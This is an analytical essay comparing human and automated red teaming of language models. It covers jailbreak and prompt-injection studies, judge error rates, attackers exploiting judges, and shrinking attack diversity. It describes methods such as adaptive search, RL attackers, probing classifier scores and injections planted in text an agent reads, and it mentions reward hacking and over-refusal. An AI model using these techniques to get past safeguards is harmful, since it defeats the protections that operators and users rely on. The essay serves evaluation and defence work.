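Much of the apparent success came from lenient judges. The method that scored 93.1% on Llama 3 8B fell to 25.2% when all three judges had to agree. Even with 50 exchanges, the best method reached 59.5% under the stricter rule, while Scale AI's red teamers reached 51.7% to 87.9% against defended versions of the same model. This suggests the red teamers had some advantage beyond the multi-turn format. But the comparison is loose because the judges, requests and time limits differed.

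Other results favor automated attackers. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, another Scale AI project, Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) had a person jailbreak a language model so that it would attack other models. The best of these attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4o on HarmBench. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) cites this work for the claim that the most capable model attackers perform as well as experienced people. That may be true against an ordinary model like GPT-4o, but the result doesn't show that model attackers would match people against specialized defenses.

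Scale AI's red teamers also had a clear lead in a test on a version of Llama 3 8B from which the researchers had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge. The red teamers recovered answers to 51.2% of the 43 questions, while the six automated methods together recovered 25.6%. But the red teamers had no time limit per question and spent 240 hours in total.

Li and colleagues show that a defense can block nearly all standard automated attacks and still fail against a patient person. They caution that their comparison is not one-to-one and doesn't show that human red teaming is superior.

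### Crucible: people who chose to automate

Crucible is a free website run by Dreadnode, where users attack chatbots in puzzles such as extracting a secret the chatbot has to protect. Users can type into a chat window or send messages from their own programs. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, from February 2024 to March 2025. The chatbots used models hosted by three providers, and some of the models changed during that period. Errors in judging success are less of a concern here than in the jailbreak studies, because the platform verifies each solution with a signed token.

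The solve rates here count each pair of user and challenge once, so someone who fails 500 times and then finds the secret counts as one success. Of roughly 6,600 pairs, 347 involved any automation. Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of those, compared with 47.6% of the purely manual ones. By individual attempt, the success rate across the whole dataset was 1.97%.

The "automated" category also includes attacks done partly by hand. If a user found a promising approach by hand and then wrote a script to try variations, the result counts as automated. More than half of the 347 pairs were hybrids of this kind, with a success rate of 63.1%, and the rest were fully automated, with a rate of 76.9%.

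The researchers inferred how users had worked from their behavior rather than asking them. They labeled a session manual if it had ten or fewer requests, and automated if it had more than 1,000 requests or more than 40 within a minute. A classifier and two language models helped with the less obvious cases. The labels therefore depend on persistence, since a person who lost interest after five messages counts as manual, and 41.1% of users never solved anything.

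Users also chose whether to automate, which can bias the comparison. Suppose 100 people try the same puzzle and automation makes no difference to their success. Twenty are experts, who solve it 80% of the time, and 80 are casual users, who solve it 40% of the time. If half of the experts write scripts and nobody else does, the success rate is 80% for automated attacks and 44% for manual ones. This gap is larger than the one on Crucible, but it is due only to who chose to automate.

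Selection can also favor manual attackers. Mulla and colleagues point out that a person who can solve a challenge in a few minutes has little reason to write a program, so people solve many of the easy challenges by hand. They also have more reason to automate when a challenge is hard.

Differences between the challenges don't seem to explain the result. If people who used automation had succeeded at the manual rate on each challenge they tried, about 48% would have succeeded, almost the same as the overall manual rate. The remaining explanations are that automation helps, that the people who use it are more skilled or persistent, or both. Random assignment, which Kaushik and colleagues used with question writers, could separate these explanations. Dreadnode sells automation for red teaming, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the study's design would be a problem whoever had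 run it.

Automated attackers also made many more attempts per session. The paper reports an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. However, 472.5 can't be the average for all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain almost twice as many attempts as the whole dataset. The dataset's total implies an average of about 70, which is still roughly nine times the manual average.

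Manual solvers were quicker when they succeeded, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automation. Mulla and colleagues suggest that human intuition is an advantage on creative tasks. They cite a person who solved one challenge creatively on the 12th attempt and an automated session that needed 614 attempts on another. But counting only successful attempts would favor quick solves anyway, and the paper is inconsistent about which tasks favor people. Mulla and colleagues write in one passage that manual solvers are quicker on challenges that need systematic exploration, but elsewhere they treat such exploration as automation's strength.

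*AIRTBench* (2025) avoids the problem of users choosing their own method by giving Crucible's challenges to language-model agents. Three models each took under 20 minutes to solve a challenge that only 6% of people had solved. On another challenge, 99 of 444 people succeeded, but the paper lists no solution by any of its 11 models. So fully automated attackers don't always outperform people on these puzzles either.

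### The Attacker Moves Second: adaptive attacks and a competition

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by a team with many members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success for most of these defenses. *The Attacker Moves Second* tuned its attacks to each defense and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, whereas Scale AI had used existing methods with default settings.

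Their search method had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite promising earlier attempts, using the target's replies and a score from another model. It could make up to 800 queries per scenario. For some defenses, they instead trained an attacker by reinforcement learning and gave it the section of the defense's paper that explained how the defense worked. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited the scoring.

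| Type of defense | Success of the adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 96–100% |
| Separate filter | 71% for one, above 90% for three |
| Hidden test that the attacker doesn't know about | 95% for one, once the attacker knew the method; above 80% on a different measure for the other |

For some targets, the success rate was lower than in these headline results. With GPT-5 Mini as the underlying model, the search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defense.

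The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests against Circuit Breakers, one of the defenses trained on known attacks, which comes from the same 2024 paper as RR and Cygnet. In Scale AI's test of RR, the six automated methods together succeeded on 8.3% and people on 51.7%. The new attacker could use the target's probabilities, which people couldn't see, and the exact models and judges may have differed. Even so, much of the human advantage in 2024 was probably due to weak automated methods.

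The researchers tested human attackers through an online competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. Its 40 challenges used ten models and five defenses. Contestants planted prompt injections in text that a simulated agent would read. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but didn't know whether a defense was active. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's task, and human judges handled appeals.

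According to the paper, contestants beat every challenge. But the share of submissions that succeeded was often very low, and for some combinations of model and defense it rounds to 0.0%. The scoring rules probably lowered this share. Shorter attacks earned more points, so contestants who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, many of which would fail.

Some of the averages are poor measures of how well a defense works. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 43.7% with one. The defense may have made attacks more likely to succeed, but the gap could also come from differences in who attacked each version and how much practice they had.

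An appendix compares people with the automated search on the 29 scenarios that both attacked:

| Attacker | Scenarios beaten |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best individual who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, up to 800 queries each | 69% |
| The two other people who tried all 29 | Less than 69% |

The 100% figure counts a scenario as beaten if any participant succeeded. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the automated search was run only once, so the group could reach 100% even if most participants were weak attackers. The search's results varied a lot between runs, and the researchers expect several runs would do considerably better.

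Comparing the search with individual people is fairer to the search, but the comparison rests on very little data. The best person led by about two scenarios out of 29. People put more effort into some scenarios than others, and only three people tried them all. The results therefore don't show whether a strong individual is better than the search, but they do show that the crowd found attacks that one run of the search missed.

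### Why the three studies disagree

| | Li and colleagues | Mulla and colleagues | *The Attacker Moves Second*, shared scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Four defenses on Llama 3 8B | 30 puzzles on various models | 29 scenarios with simulated agents |
| People | Experienced red teamers | Anyone who signed up | Competition entrants |
| Machine method | Six existing methods, default settings | Users' own programs, often combined with manual work | Search that adapts to the target |
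| Access | Chat for people; weights for two methods | Replies only | Agent's behavior; also filter scores for the search |
| Attempts | Up to 30 minutes per person; one message per automated attack | Up to the user; many more with automation | Up to hundreds of people; one search run of up to 800 queries |
| Judge | GPT-4o and human reviewers | Verified solution | Program, with human judges for contestants' appeals |
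| Result | People 52–88%, six methods together 8–68% (three open defenses) | Automated 69.5%, manual 47.6% | People together 100%, best person 75%, search 69% |

The studies disagree mostly because they compare different groups of people with different automated methods. Scale AI chose experts and let them hold whole conversations, while its automated attacks were limited to one message and were not tuned. Crucible's manual group included every casual visitor, while its automated group consisted of people with the skill and motivation to write programs. The competition pooled the best attempts of many people and compared them with a single run of a strong search method.

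These results conflict less than they seem to. Skilled people can easily outperform generic automated attacks, but an attack tuned to the target can do almost as well as a very good individual attacker. A large crowd can still find successful attacks that a single automated run misses. Crucible provides weaker evidence that people do better with automation than without it, but it isn't evidence that a machine can replace the person who writes the program.

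*The Attacker Moves Second* concluded in October 2025 that human attackers were still often more successful than automated ones. GPT-Red's results make that less certain for 2026, although its reported advantage was over a human average. Some researchers still use both kinds of attacker. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tests a defense against prompt injection with automated attackers and seven experts, who worked for 144 hours. The experts submitted 2,894 attack strategies, 386 of which succeeded against at least one model. The study also combines the human and automated results by counting a target as compromised if either kind of attacker succeeds. This is a sensible way to test a defense, but the combined result can't be used to compare the attackers.

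## Checking that a machine-made example is a real failure

An automated attacker can produce more apparent failures than anyone has time to read, so developers usually use a model or program, called an automated judge, to decide whether each attack succeeded. Some of these successes will be false, either because the example is bad or because the judge scores a harmless or useless reply as harmful.

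*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found both problems in jailbreak research. One machine-written set of "forbidden" requests asked whether the user's symptoms meant cancer, without listing any symptoms. A set written by people asked for classified information that presumably no model has. The problem with judges appeared in the results for a jailbreak whose developers had reported 43% success against GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the model didn't refuse, but its replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent and so didn't help the user.

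### Rare failures and small error rates

Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts, and 1% of them cause a real failure. The judge catches 90% of the real failures and wrongly flags 2% of the other attempts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No failure | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 flagged items are real, or about 31%, even though the judge is right on 98% of attempts. The measured attack success rate is also too high. If α is the true rate, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

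measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches and FPR is the share of other attempts that it wrongly flags. Here that comes to 2.88%, almost three times the true rate.

The same judge would do well against a weak target. If 10% of attempts caused real failures, 83% of the flagged items would be real. If only 0.1% did, 4% would be. So a judge that was good enough for an older model may flag mostly false failures when used on a more robust one.

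### Why a search collects the judge's mistakes

The example assumes that the attacker doesn't use the judge's verdicts. But many attackers keep whatever the judge flags or train on its verdicts, as the attacker in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* did. Even repetition alone can produce false successes. If a target never fails and the judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging each reply, 50 tries at one goal will produce at least one "success" 64% of the time.

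An attacker that learns can cause more harm than this, because it can find the mistakes that the judge makes repeatedly. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied this process in a small model learning mathematics with a judge's verdict as its only reward. The paper calculated each worthless answer pattern's "exposure", which is the share of answers that use the pattern multiplied by the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 answers per training step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time receives about six rewards per step. Each reward makes the pattern more common, so it receives more rewards in later steps.

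The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none on easy ones. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, but in only six was it also the one the judge accepted most often. On hard problems, an answer that fools the judge is often the only one in its group to earn a reward, so training strongly favors it. An attacker facing a robust target is probably in a similar position, since it rarely earns a reward by finding a real failure.

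A more accurate judge was not always harder to exploit. The model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three hard-problem runs, but exploited another with 93.3% accuracy in only one of them. However, Lyu and colleagues had planted the patterns in the starting model. Without that step, none took hold within 300 training steps.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews similar experiments in which the checker's reward kept rising while the true quality of the answers stalled or fell. In one, 88% of the false positives were empty outputs.

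*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines Best-of-N, a red-teaming attack that samples up to 10,000 replies and keeps those a judge labels harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after a correction for the judge's false positives.

### How often judges are wrong

Early judges mostly overrated attacks. Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies on a scale that they converted to run from 0 to 1, then compared the median ratings with nine automated judges. A program that looked for refusal phrases overrated replies by an average of 0.48, and one judge based on GPT-4 overrated them by 0.21. Their own judge, StrongREJECT, was off by only 0.01 on average. Its score is

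score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A reply that cheerfully agrees to help and then says nothing useful scores close to zero.

Souly and colleagues also found a reason why a jailbreak can stop a model from refusing and still get a useless answer. They tried 37 jailbreaks on a model without safety training, which would have answered without them. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to make this model's answers worse.

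Later audits show that judges with good average performance can still do poorly on unfamiliar replies. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open judges on 100 replies, then had a language model rewrite the replies as stories. The human labels stayed the same, but three of the four judges missed more of the harmful replies in story form.

| Judge | Harmless replies flagged | Harmful replies missed | Missed when written as a story |
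|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 22% | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 50% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 12% |

Two audits from 2026 seem to contradict each other. One of them, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), compared six judges on two sets of human-labeled replies, most of them from old target models. StrongREJECT agreed with the human labels on 89.5% of one set and 93.0% of the other. The best judge, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with the labels on 92.3% and 95.2%, and wrongly flagged 5.8% and 3.9% of the unsuccessful attacks. At the 1% failure rate in the example above, even a false-positive rate of 3.9% would mean that only about one flagged item in five was real.

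*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results. It uses 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models. Its four judges were right slightly more than half the time on an equal mix of harmful and harmless replies. HarmBench's judge scored 45% on one model's replies to direct requests.

The difference probably comes mostly from how the researchers chose the replies. People labeled only those that another judge, a small version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged. That judge had therefore wrongly flagged every harmless reply in the set, and most plain refusals were presumably gone. "Coin flip" may be a fair description when a developer uses a second judge to clean up the first one's output, but it is too harsh for judges on ordinary replies.

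A judge's errors can also distort comparisons between attackers or targets if it makes different errors on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail on half of all attacks, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. It reports success rates of 46% and 60% because its mix of false alarms and missed failures differs between the two systems. The researchers suggest that attacks using nonsense strings may produce more garbled replies, which judges wrongly flag as failures. Since people rarely write such strings, this error would inflate the success rate of machine attackers relative to human ones.

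### Disputed labels in human-written data

The reliability of human-written data as a standard is easy to overestimate. For Adversarial NLI, Nie and colleagues report agreement between checkers (Fleiss's kappa) of 0.72, 0.69 and 0.68 for the three rounds, about the same as the 0.70 for the ordinary dataset SNLI. But these figures cover only the development and test sets. The researchers had already discarded examples on which the checkers could not agree, and had put into the training set those where checkers overruled the writer.

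Other figures suggest more disagreement. *NOPE* (2021) reports that 13.0% of Adversarial NLI items had no majority label, compared with 2.0% for SNLI and 1.8% for MNLI. Labels were unanimous for 41.6% of the Adversarial NLI items and about 58% of the SNLI and MNLI items. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) reports that ambiguity explains much of the disagreement over inference labels, and that individual workers can recognize it. Asking checkers whether an item is ambiguous may therefore be more useful than settling their disagreements by majority vote.

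How much people agree on harm depends on the material. In Anthropic's 2022 project, three reviewers of crowdworkers' conversations had a kappa of only 0.55 on whether an attack had succeeded. One of Mu's two datasets has a Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, of 0.82. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports 95% agreement among three experts on 100 items, and 88% for the best of several older judges. The measures aren't directly comparable, but people seem to agree more easily about a single reply to a blatant request than about a whole conversation.

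Some of a judge's "errors" are disagreements among people. A careless checker's mistakes are mostly scattered, but an automated search can find the same mistake in a judge thousands of times.

### What false examples do in training

The damage from a false example depends on why it is false. If the request was harmful but the target's reply was useless, and the judge still marked the attack as a success, training the target to refuse that request wastes some effort but does little harm. If the request was legitimate and the reply was helpful, the same training teaches the target to refuse something it should answer. The dog owner's question about home remedies in AutoRed could be an example of the second case.

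Models learn to refuse harmless requests even from correctly labeled data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes a user who asks how to "kill" a Python process, meaning stop a program. A model with stronger refusal training may refuse because of the word. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces the problem to cues that models learn from harmful training prompts. Adding 248 harmless examples with the same cues balanced safety and helpfulness better than adding about 22,000 general ones. *FalseReject* (2025) offers a larger set for the same purpose, with 16,000 harmless prompts that look harmful.

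The form of the training response also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that training a model on the explanation for a refusal, without the refusal statement, reduced needless refusals and rarely made the model less safe.

If harmful prompts can have this effect, harmless prompts labeled as harmful should make it worse. That is an inference, because these studies didn't vary the share of false examples.

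In reinforcement learning, a false positive rewards the attacker for a worthless attack and penalizes the defender for a good reply. If a judge misses harmful replies written as stories, the defender never learns to stop producing them.

### Which checks can be automated

The best automated check is to give the attacker a goal that a program can verify, such as making an agent delete a folder or reveal a secret. This removes most disputes about meaning, but the attacker can still exploit a badly chosen goal. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, one attacker earned high scores by exploiting a known bias of language models, so those scores didn't measure the strength of the defense.

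A program can also screen requests before an attack by sending them unchanged to several models. Souly and colleagues kept only the requests that the latest models refused. By contrast, the unmodified requests in Chu and colleagues' evaluation, including the one about dating apps, "succeeded" 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. Screening this way doesn't work for questions like AutoRed's, which are designed to look harmless.

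Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In the worked example, a second judge with the same error rates but independent errors would leave 81 real failures and about 4 false ones. If it made exactly the same mistakes as the first, it would leave all 198 false ones. The evidence in *A Coin Flip for Safety* is closer to the second case, because when the other three judges were all wrong about a reply, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time. Disagreement between judges is still a cheap way to choose which items people should read.

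People can also check a random sample. For *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), researchers read 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs and found three false positives and no missed failures. This is good practice, but no misses in 50 runs is still compatible with almost 6% of unflagged runs being failures. In the worked example, the judge missed 10 failures among 9,712 unflagged items, so a sample of 50 would very likely contain none of them.

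A sample can also correct the overall success rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's error rates from items that people have labeled too. Rearranging the earlier formula then gives

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

With the numbers above, this is (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), which recovers the true 1%. But when failures are rare, a small error in the false-positive rate can change the estimate a lot. If the false-positive rate measured on the sample had been 2.5% instead of 2%, the estimate would fall to about 0.4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns against assuming that error rates measured on one model apply to another.

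The correction gives a better estimate of how many failures are real, but it doesn't show which ones are. For training data, someone with enough expertise still has to read the flagged items. People also have to decide what counts as a failure. The labelers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* could count malicious code as harmful even if it wouldn't run, because the model had tried to comply. Souly and colleagues instead wanted to measure how useful the reply would be to an attacker. The first standard makes sense for training a model to refuse, and the second for estimating how dangerous the model is.

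## Which failures people find and machines miss

Even when a developer has confirmed that every attack in a collection caused a real failure, thousands of them may have caused the same one. People may therefore be worth paying even when machines succeed more often, if they find kinds of failure that machines don't. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which compared an automated attacker called Anvil with participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for jailbreaks. Anvil found more severe jailbreaks, but people used more kinds of attack.

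### Anvil against the bounty participants

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as its hundreds of bounty participants combined. *Previous goals* (2026), an archive page of Anthropic's safety roadmap, reports that the company achieved this in October with an automated system. The comparison covers bounties run between April 20 and September 11, 2026, against classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Across 24 pairings of eight questions with three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

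That page doesn't name the system, but its figures match those for Anvil in 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). This is a Chinese press report on the technical post in which Anthropic introduced Anvil in November. Anvil runs many independent Claude sessions in parallel. Each session attacks a target model and its classifiers, then revises its requests based on the replies. Researchers can also supply starting strategies.

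This is a fairer comparison than OpenAI's for GPT-Red because it uses the best human result rather than what was probably an average. Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average after the same number of requests, so speed alone doesn't explain the result. However, the same eight questions recur with each classifier, so the 24 pairings are not separate tests. The human results were also often weak. In one bounty, participants spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. On the remaining four, any working jailbreak would presumably have beaten the human result.

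Anvil and the bounty participants may also have had different access to the classifier. Reporting on a separate cybersecurity test, 智东西 says Anthropic's previous automated attacker lacked a tool for probing the classifier's scores, which implies that Anvil has one. Bounty participants probably couldn't see those scores. A slight drop in the score after a rewording shows an attacker that it is getting closer, even when the request is still blocked.

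### The 54 groups of strategies

Anthropic's researchers sampled attack records from each side to compare the kinds of attack. Claude then described the strategy in each record and sorted the strategies into 54 groups.

| Who used the strategy | Groups | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | Anvil's average was higher in 21 groups |
| People only | 18 | Median of 0.38 |
| Anvil only | 6 | Median of 0.65 |

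People used 48 of the 54 kinds of attack, and Anvil used 36. Anvil reproduced most of the kinds people used, as 智东西 points out, but it missed more than a third of them, while people missed only a sixth of Anvil's.

The difference in scores may partly reflect how the two sides work. An adaptive attacker drops strategies that aren't working, so its weak ideas may leave few records, while people in a bounty try many strategies, including bad ones. A strategy can therefore be in the "people only" row because Anvil tried it briefly and moved on, or because Claude judged it unpromising and never tried it. The medians also don't show how well the best strategies in each row did. Half of the 18 human-only groups scored at least 0.38, and a defender would want to know how high the top few scored. The median for Anvil comes from only six groups.

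Sampling is a bigger problem. If a strategy appears in a share *p* of one side's records, a random sample of *n* records misses it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the strategy appears in 1% of records, a sample of 100 misses it 37% of the time and a sample of 300 misses it 5% of the time.

Suppose people and a machine use the same ten rare strategies, each in 1% of their records. With 100 records from each side, about 2.3 strategies would be expected to appear only in the human records and 2.3 only in the machine records. With 300 human records and 100 machine records, the expected counts are about 3.5 and 0.3. Unequal samples can therefore produce a lopsided result like 18 to 6 where no difference exists. 智东西 gives neither the sample sizes nor the version of Claude that did the sorting, so it is hard to tell how much of the human lead is real. Repeating the count on equal samples of increasing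 size would help, because a real difference should persist as the samples grow.

The count also depends on how Claude sorted the attacks. If Claude had used broader groups, some human-only strategies would have merged with shared ones. Another copy of Claude wrote some of the attacks, and Claude may divide human writing more or less finely than text in its own style. People could check this by sorting a few hundred of the records without knowing who wrote them.

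Even with these problems, people probably did try a wider range of strategies. They were many individuals with different backgrounds, while Anvil's parallel sessions all ran on Claude and presumably shared its tendencies. But the list of 18 will soon be out of date, because Anthropic found that Anvil usually succeeds more often when it runs on a stronger version of Claude, and researchers can add the human-only strategies to its starting list.

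### Three ways to measure coverage

Sorting attacks into groups is one way to measure coverage. Another is to measure how far apart their embeddings are. Tava takes all the attacks that an attacker writes for one harmful goal and averages the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between every pair. Adding up these averages over all goals and dividing by the same sum for the untrained attacker gives a ratio called Attack Diversity Retention:

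retention = Σ *d*(trained) / Σ *d*(untrained),

where *d* is the average distance for one goal. Suppose an attacker writes three attacks on a single goal, and the distances between them are 0.30, 0.24 and 0.18, for an average of 0.24. After training, the distances are 0.18, 0.15 and 0.12, for an average of 0.15. Retention is then 0.15 / 0.24, or about 0.63, so the attacker has lost 37% of its original spread.

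Embedding distance needs no list of categories, but it responds to features that have nothing to do with strategy. In Tava's data, longer attacks were closer together even before any training. It can also disagree with a count of groups. Tava sorted successful attacks into seven broad families by matching each one to the nearest of seven short descriptions. At the end of training, one attacker drew 79% of its successes from a single family, while another spread them over four families with 17% to 32% each. Yet both had lost about 37% of their embedding spread. The second attacker was apparently still using several approaches, but using each in a more uniform way. (The two measures come from different sets of attacks, so the comparison is loose.)

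Neither measure shows whether two attacks exploit the same weakness. Trying the attacks on several models gives some evidence. If five attacks with very different wording all beat models A and B but fail on model C, they may well depend on one weakness that A and B share. An attack that beats only C probably depends on something else. This works poorly with few models, because many unrelated weaknesses will produce the same pattern. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, for example, tests its attackers on two models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, so there are only three patterns a successful attack can show. It can beat the first model, the second, or both.

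In another of Anthropic's tests, attackers tried to extract a model's hidden reasoning. Human experts needed roughly 102,000 requests to get their first substantial leak. Within the same number of requests, Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks. This is impressive breadth, but it doesn't show how many different tricks Anvil found, because a single trick could have worked on all 38 tasks. Anthropic also found that the worst leaks Anvil and the experts obtained were about equally severe.

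### Why training narrows an attacker

Suppose an attacker has two tricks and starts by using them equally often. Trick A works half the time and trick B a quarter of the time. After each round, the attacker trains on its successful attacks, and in the next round it uses the two tricks in the same proportions as in those successes.

| Round | Share using A | Share using B | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
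| 1 | 50% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 89% | 11% | 47.2% |

The attacker has learned nothing new and has almost stopped using B, but its success rate rises every round, so a developer who watched only that column would think it was improving. If the two tricks exploit different weaknesses, the training data now contains little about the weakness that B exploits.

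Reinforcement learning creates the same pressure. Tava used GRPO (group-relative policy optimization), in which the attacker writes 16 attacks on one goal and earns 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The training program then calculates each attack's advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If one attack in 16 succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9 and each failure's is about −0.26. Training makes the successful attack much more likely and the others slightly less likely, including any that came close to exposing a new weakness. The hundredth success with the same trick earns the same reward as the first. If all 16 attacks succeed, every advantage is zero, so the reward does not push the attacker toward different attacks.

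Tava's experiment reproduces an earlier finding by Bullwinkel and colleagues and shows how large the effect can be. It used Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker and Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, as the defender. In each of three runs, the attacker was updated 24 times and the defender 12 times.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-try success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-try success at the final check | 85% | 58% | 77% |
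| Spread retained at the final check | 63% | 61% | 63% |
| Near-duplicates before training | 4.5% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Near-duplicates after the last update | 21.2% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

The success rates are for attacks on the original defender, before it had any training. Given eight tries, all three attackers succeeded on every goal by the end.

Some of the narrowing may be due to length, since attacks roughly doubled in length in two of the runs. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, spread fell by 28% to 32% instead of 37% to 39%. In two of the runs, spread rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting level before falling, so a test that stopped after one or two updates would have shown an increase.

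Training the defender at the same time did not prevent the narrowing, possibly because the defender learned too slowly. It trained on at most 64 successful attacks per round, and the attacker's median success rate against it rose from about 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three. OpenAI reported less repetition with self-play, but GPT-Red also faced several defenders at once. Tava had no comparison run with a fixed defender, so it is unclear whether training the defender helped.

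NVIDIA researchers built the general-purpose attacker in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* from Qwen3-8B. Its variety comes from its training prompts. A much larger model first writes specific examples of each harmful goal and ways of disguising a request, and combining these gives 36,220 different prompts. The reward is low for an attack in the wrong format, slightly higher for a properly formatted attack that fails, and high for one that succeeds, with no bonus for variety.

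Training made the attacker more successful, even on kinds of goals the researchers had left out of training. The attacks lost some variety, but much less than in Tava's experiment. The varied prompts may be the reason, although the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Training also narrows what an attacker tries if the judge detects several kinds of harm and one is much easier to provoke. The NVIDIA researchers give the example of an attacker that learns to elicit only profanity, even though the judge would also reward other failures. Their solution is to name the goal in each prompt and report success separately for each goal.

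An attacker model can also miss failures because of its own safeguards. When Anthropic turned on the safeguards of the model behind Anvil, those safeguards blocked up to 97% of Anvil's sessions, most of them at the first request. However, the NVIDIA researchers built a useful attacker from an ordinary safety-trained model, so the problem depends on how strict the safeguards are.

### Paying for variety

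An obvious remedy is to reward the attacker for varying its attacks. Tava mentions three ways to do this. Curiosity-driven red teaming adds a reward for novelty, and Rainbow Teaming uses quality-diversity search. OpenAI's 2024 work on diverse and effective red teaming, by Beutel and colleagues, rewards attacks that differ from the attacker's earlier attempts.

The effect of a novelty reward is sensitive to its weight. Suppose an attacker can repeat a familiar trick, try a new one or write nonsense, and its expected reward is the chance of success plus this weight times the attack's distance from earlier ones.

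| Attack | Chance of success | Distance | Reward, weight 0 | Reward, weight 0.6 | Reward, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar trick | 50% | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| New trick | 25% | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Nonsense | 0% | 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

The attacker repeats itself when novelty isn't rewarded, and writes nonsense when the novelty reward has a weight of 1. The new trick is the best choice only when the weight is between about 0.5 and 0.83, and that range will shift during training as the trick becomes familiar. Rewarding novelty only when an attack succeeds removes the incentive to write nonsense, but it gives an attacker that rarely succeeds little reward for exploring.

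A novelty objective also rewards any change that increases the measured distance between attacks. If that distance is computed from embeddings, the attacker can earn the reward by putting the same trick in a new setting or an odd style. A developer who trains with one measure of variety should therefore check the resulting attacks with another, preferably one based on which targets they succeed against.

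Quality-diversity search does not require choosing a weight. The program keeps a grid of categories, such as kinds of harm crossed with kinds of attack, and stores the best attack found so far in each cell. A new attack replaces the one in its cell only if it scores higher. An attack that scores 0.38 is therefore kept alongside one that scores 0.65 if they belong in different cells, whereas a search for the highest score would discard it.

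The search can't reward a kind of attack that has no cell, and it puts effort into cells where there may be nothing to find. If a model decides which cell an attack belongs in, the attacker can also fill cells by exploiting that model's mistakes. Groups that only people discovered, such as the 18 in Anthropic's comparison, would be good candidates for new cells.

Rewarding an attacker for differing from its earlier attempts helps prevent repetition, but it doesn't indicate which new directions are worth trying, and many of them are useless.

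### Three kinds of creativity

The claim that people are more creative than machines can mean three things, and the evidence differs for each. Suppose a bank wants its chat assistant never to reveal a customer's balance. An attacker could find a new phrasing of a request that the assistant usually refuses. While everyone else attacks through the chat window, an attacker could also find a new class of attack, such as hiding instructions in a document that the assistant reads. Or an attacker could identify a kind of failure that nobody at the bank had listed, such as the assistant confirming whether a given person has an account.

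| Comparison | New phrasing | New class of attack | New idea of what could go wrong |
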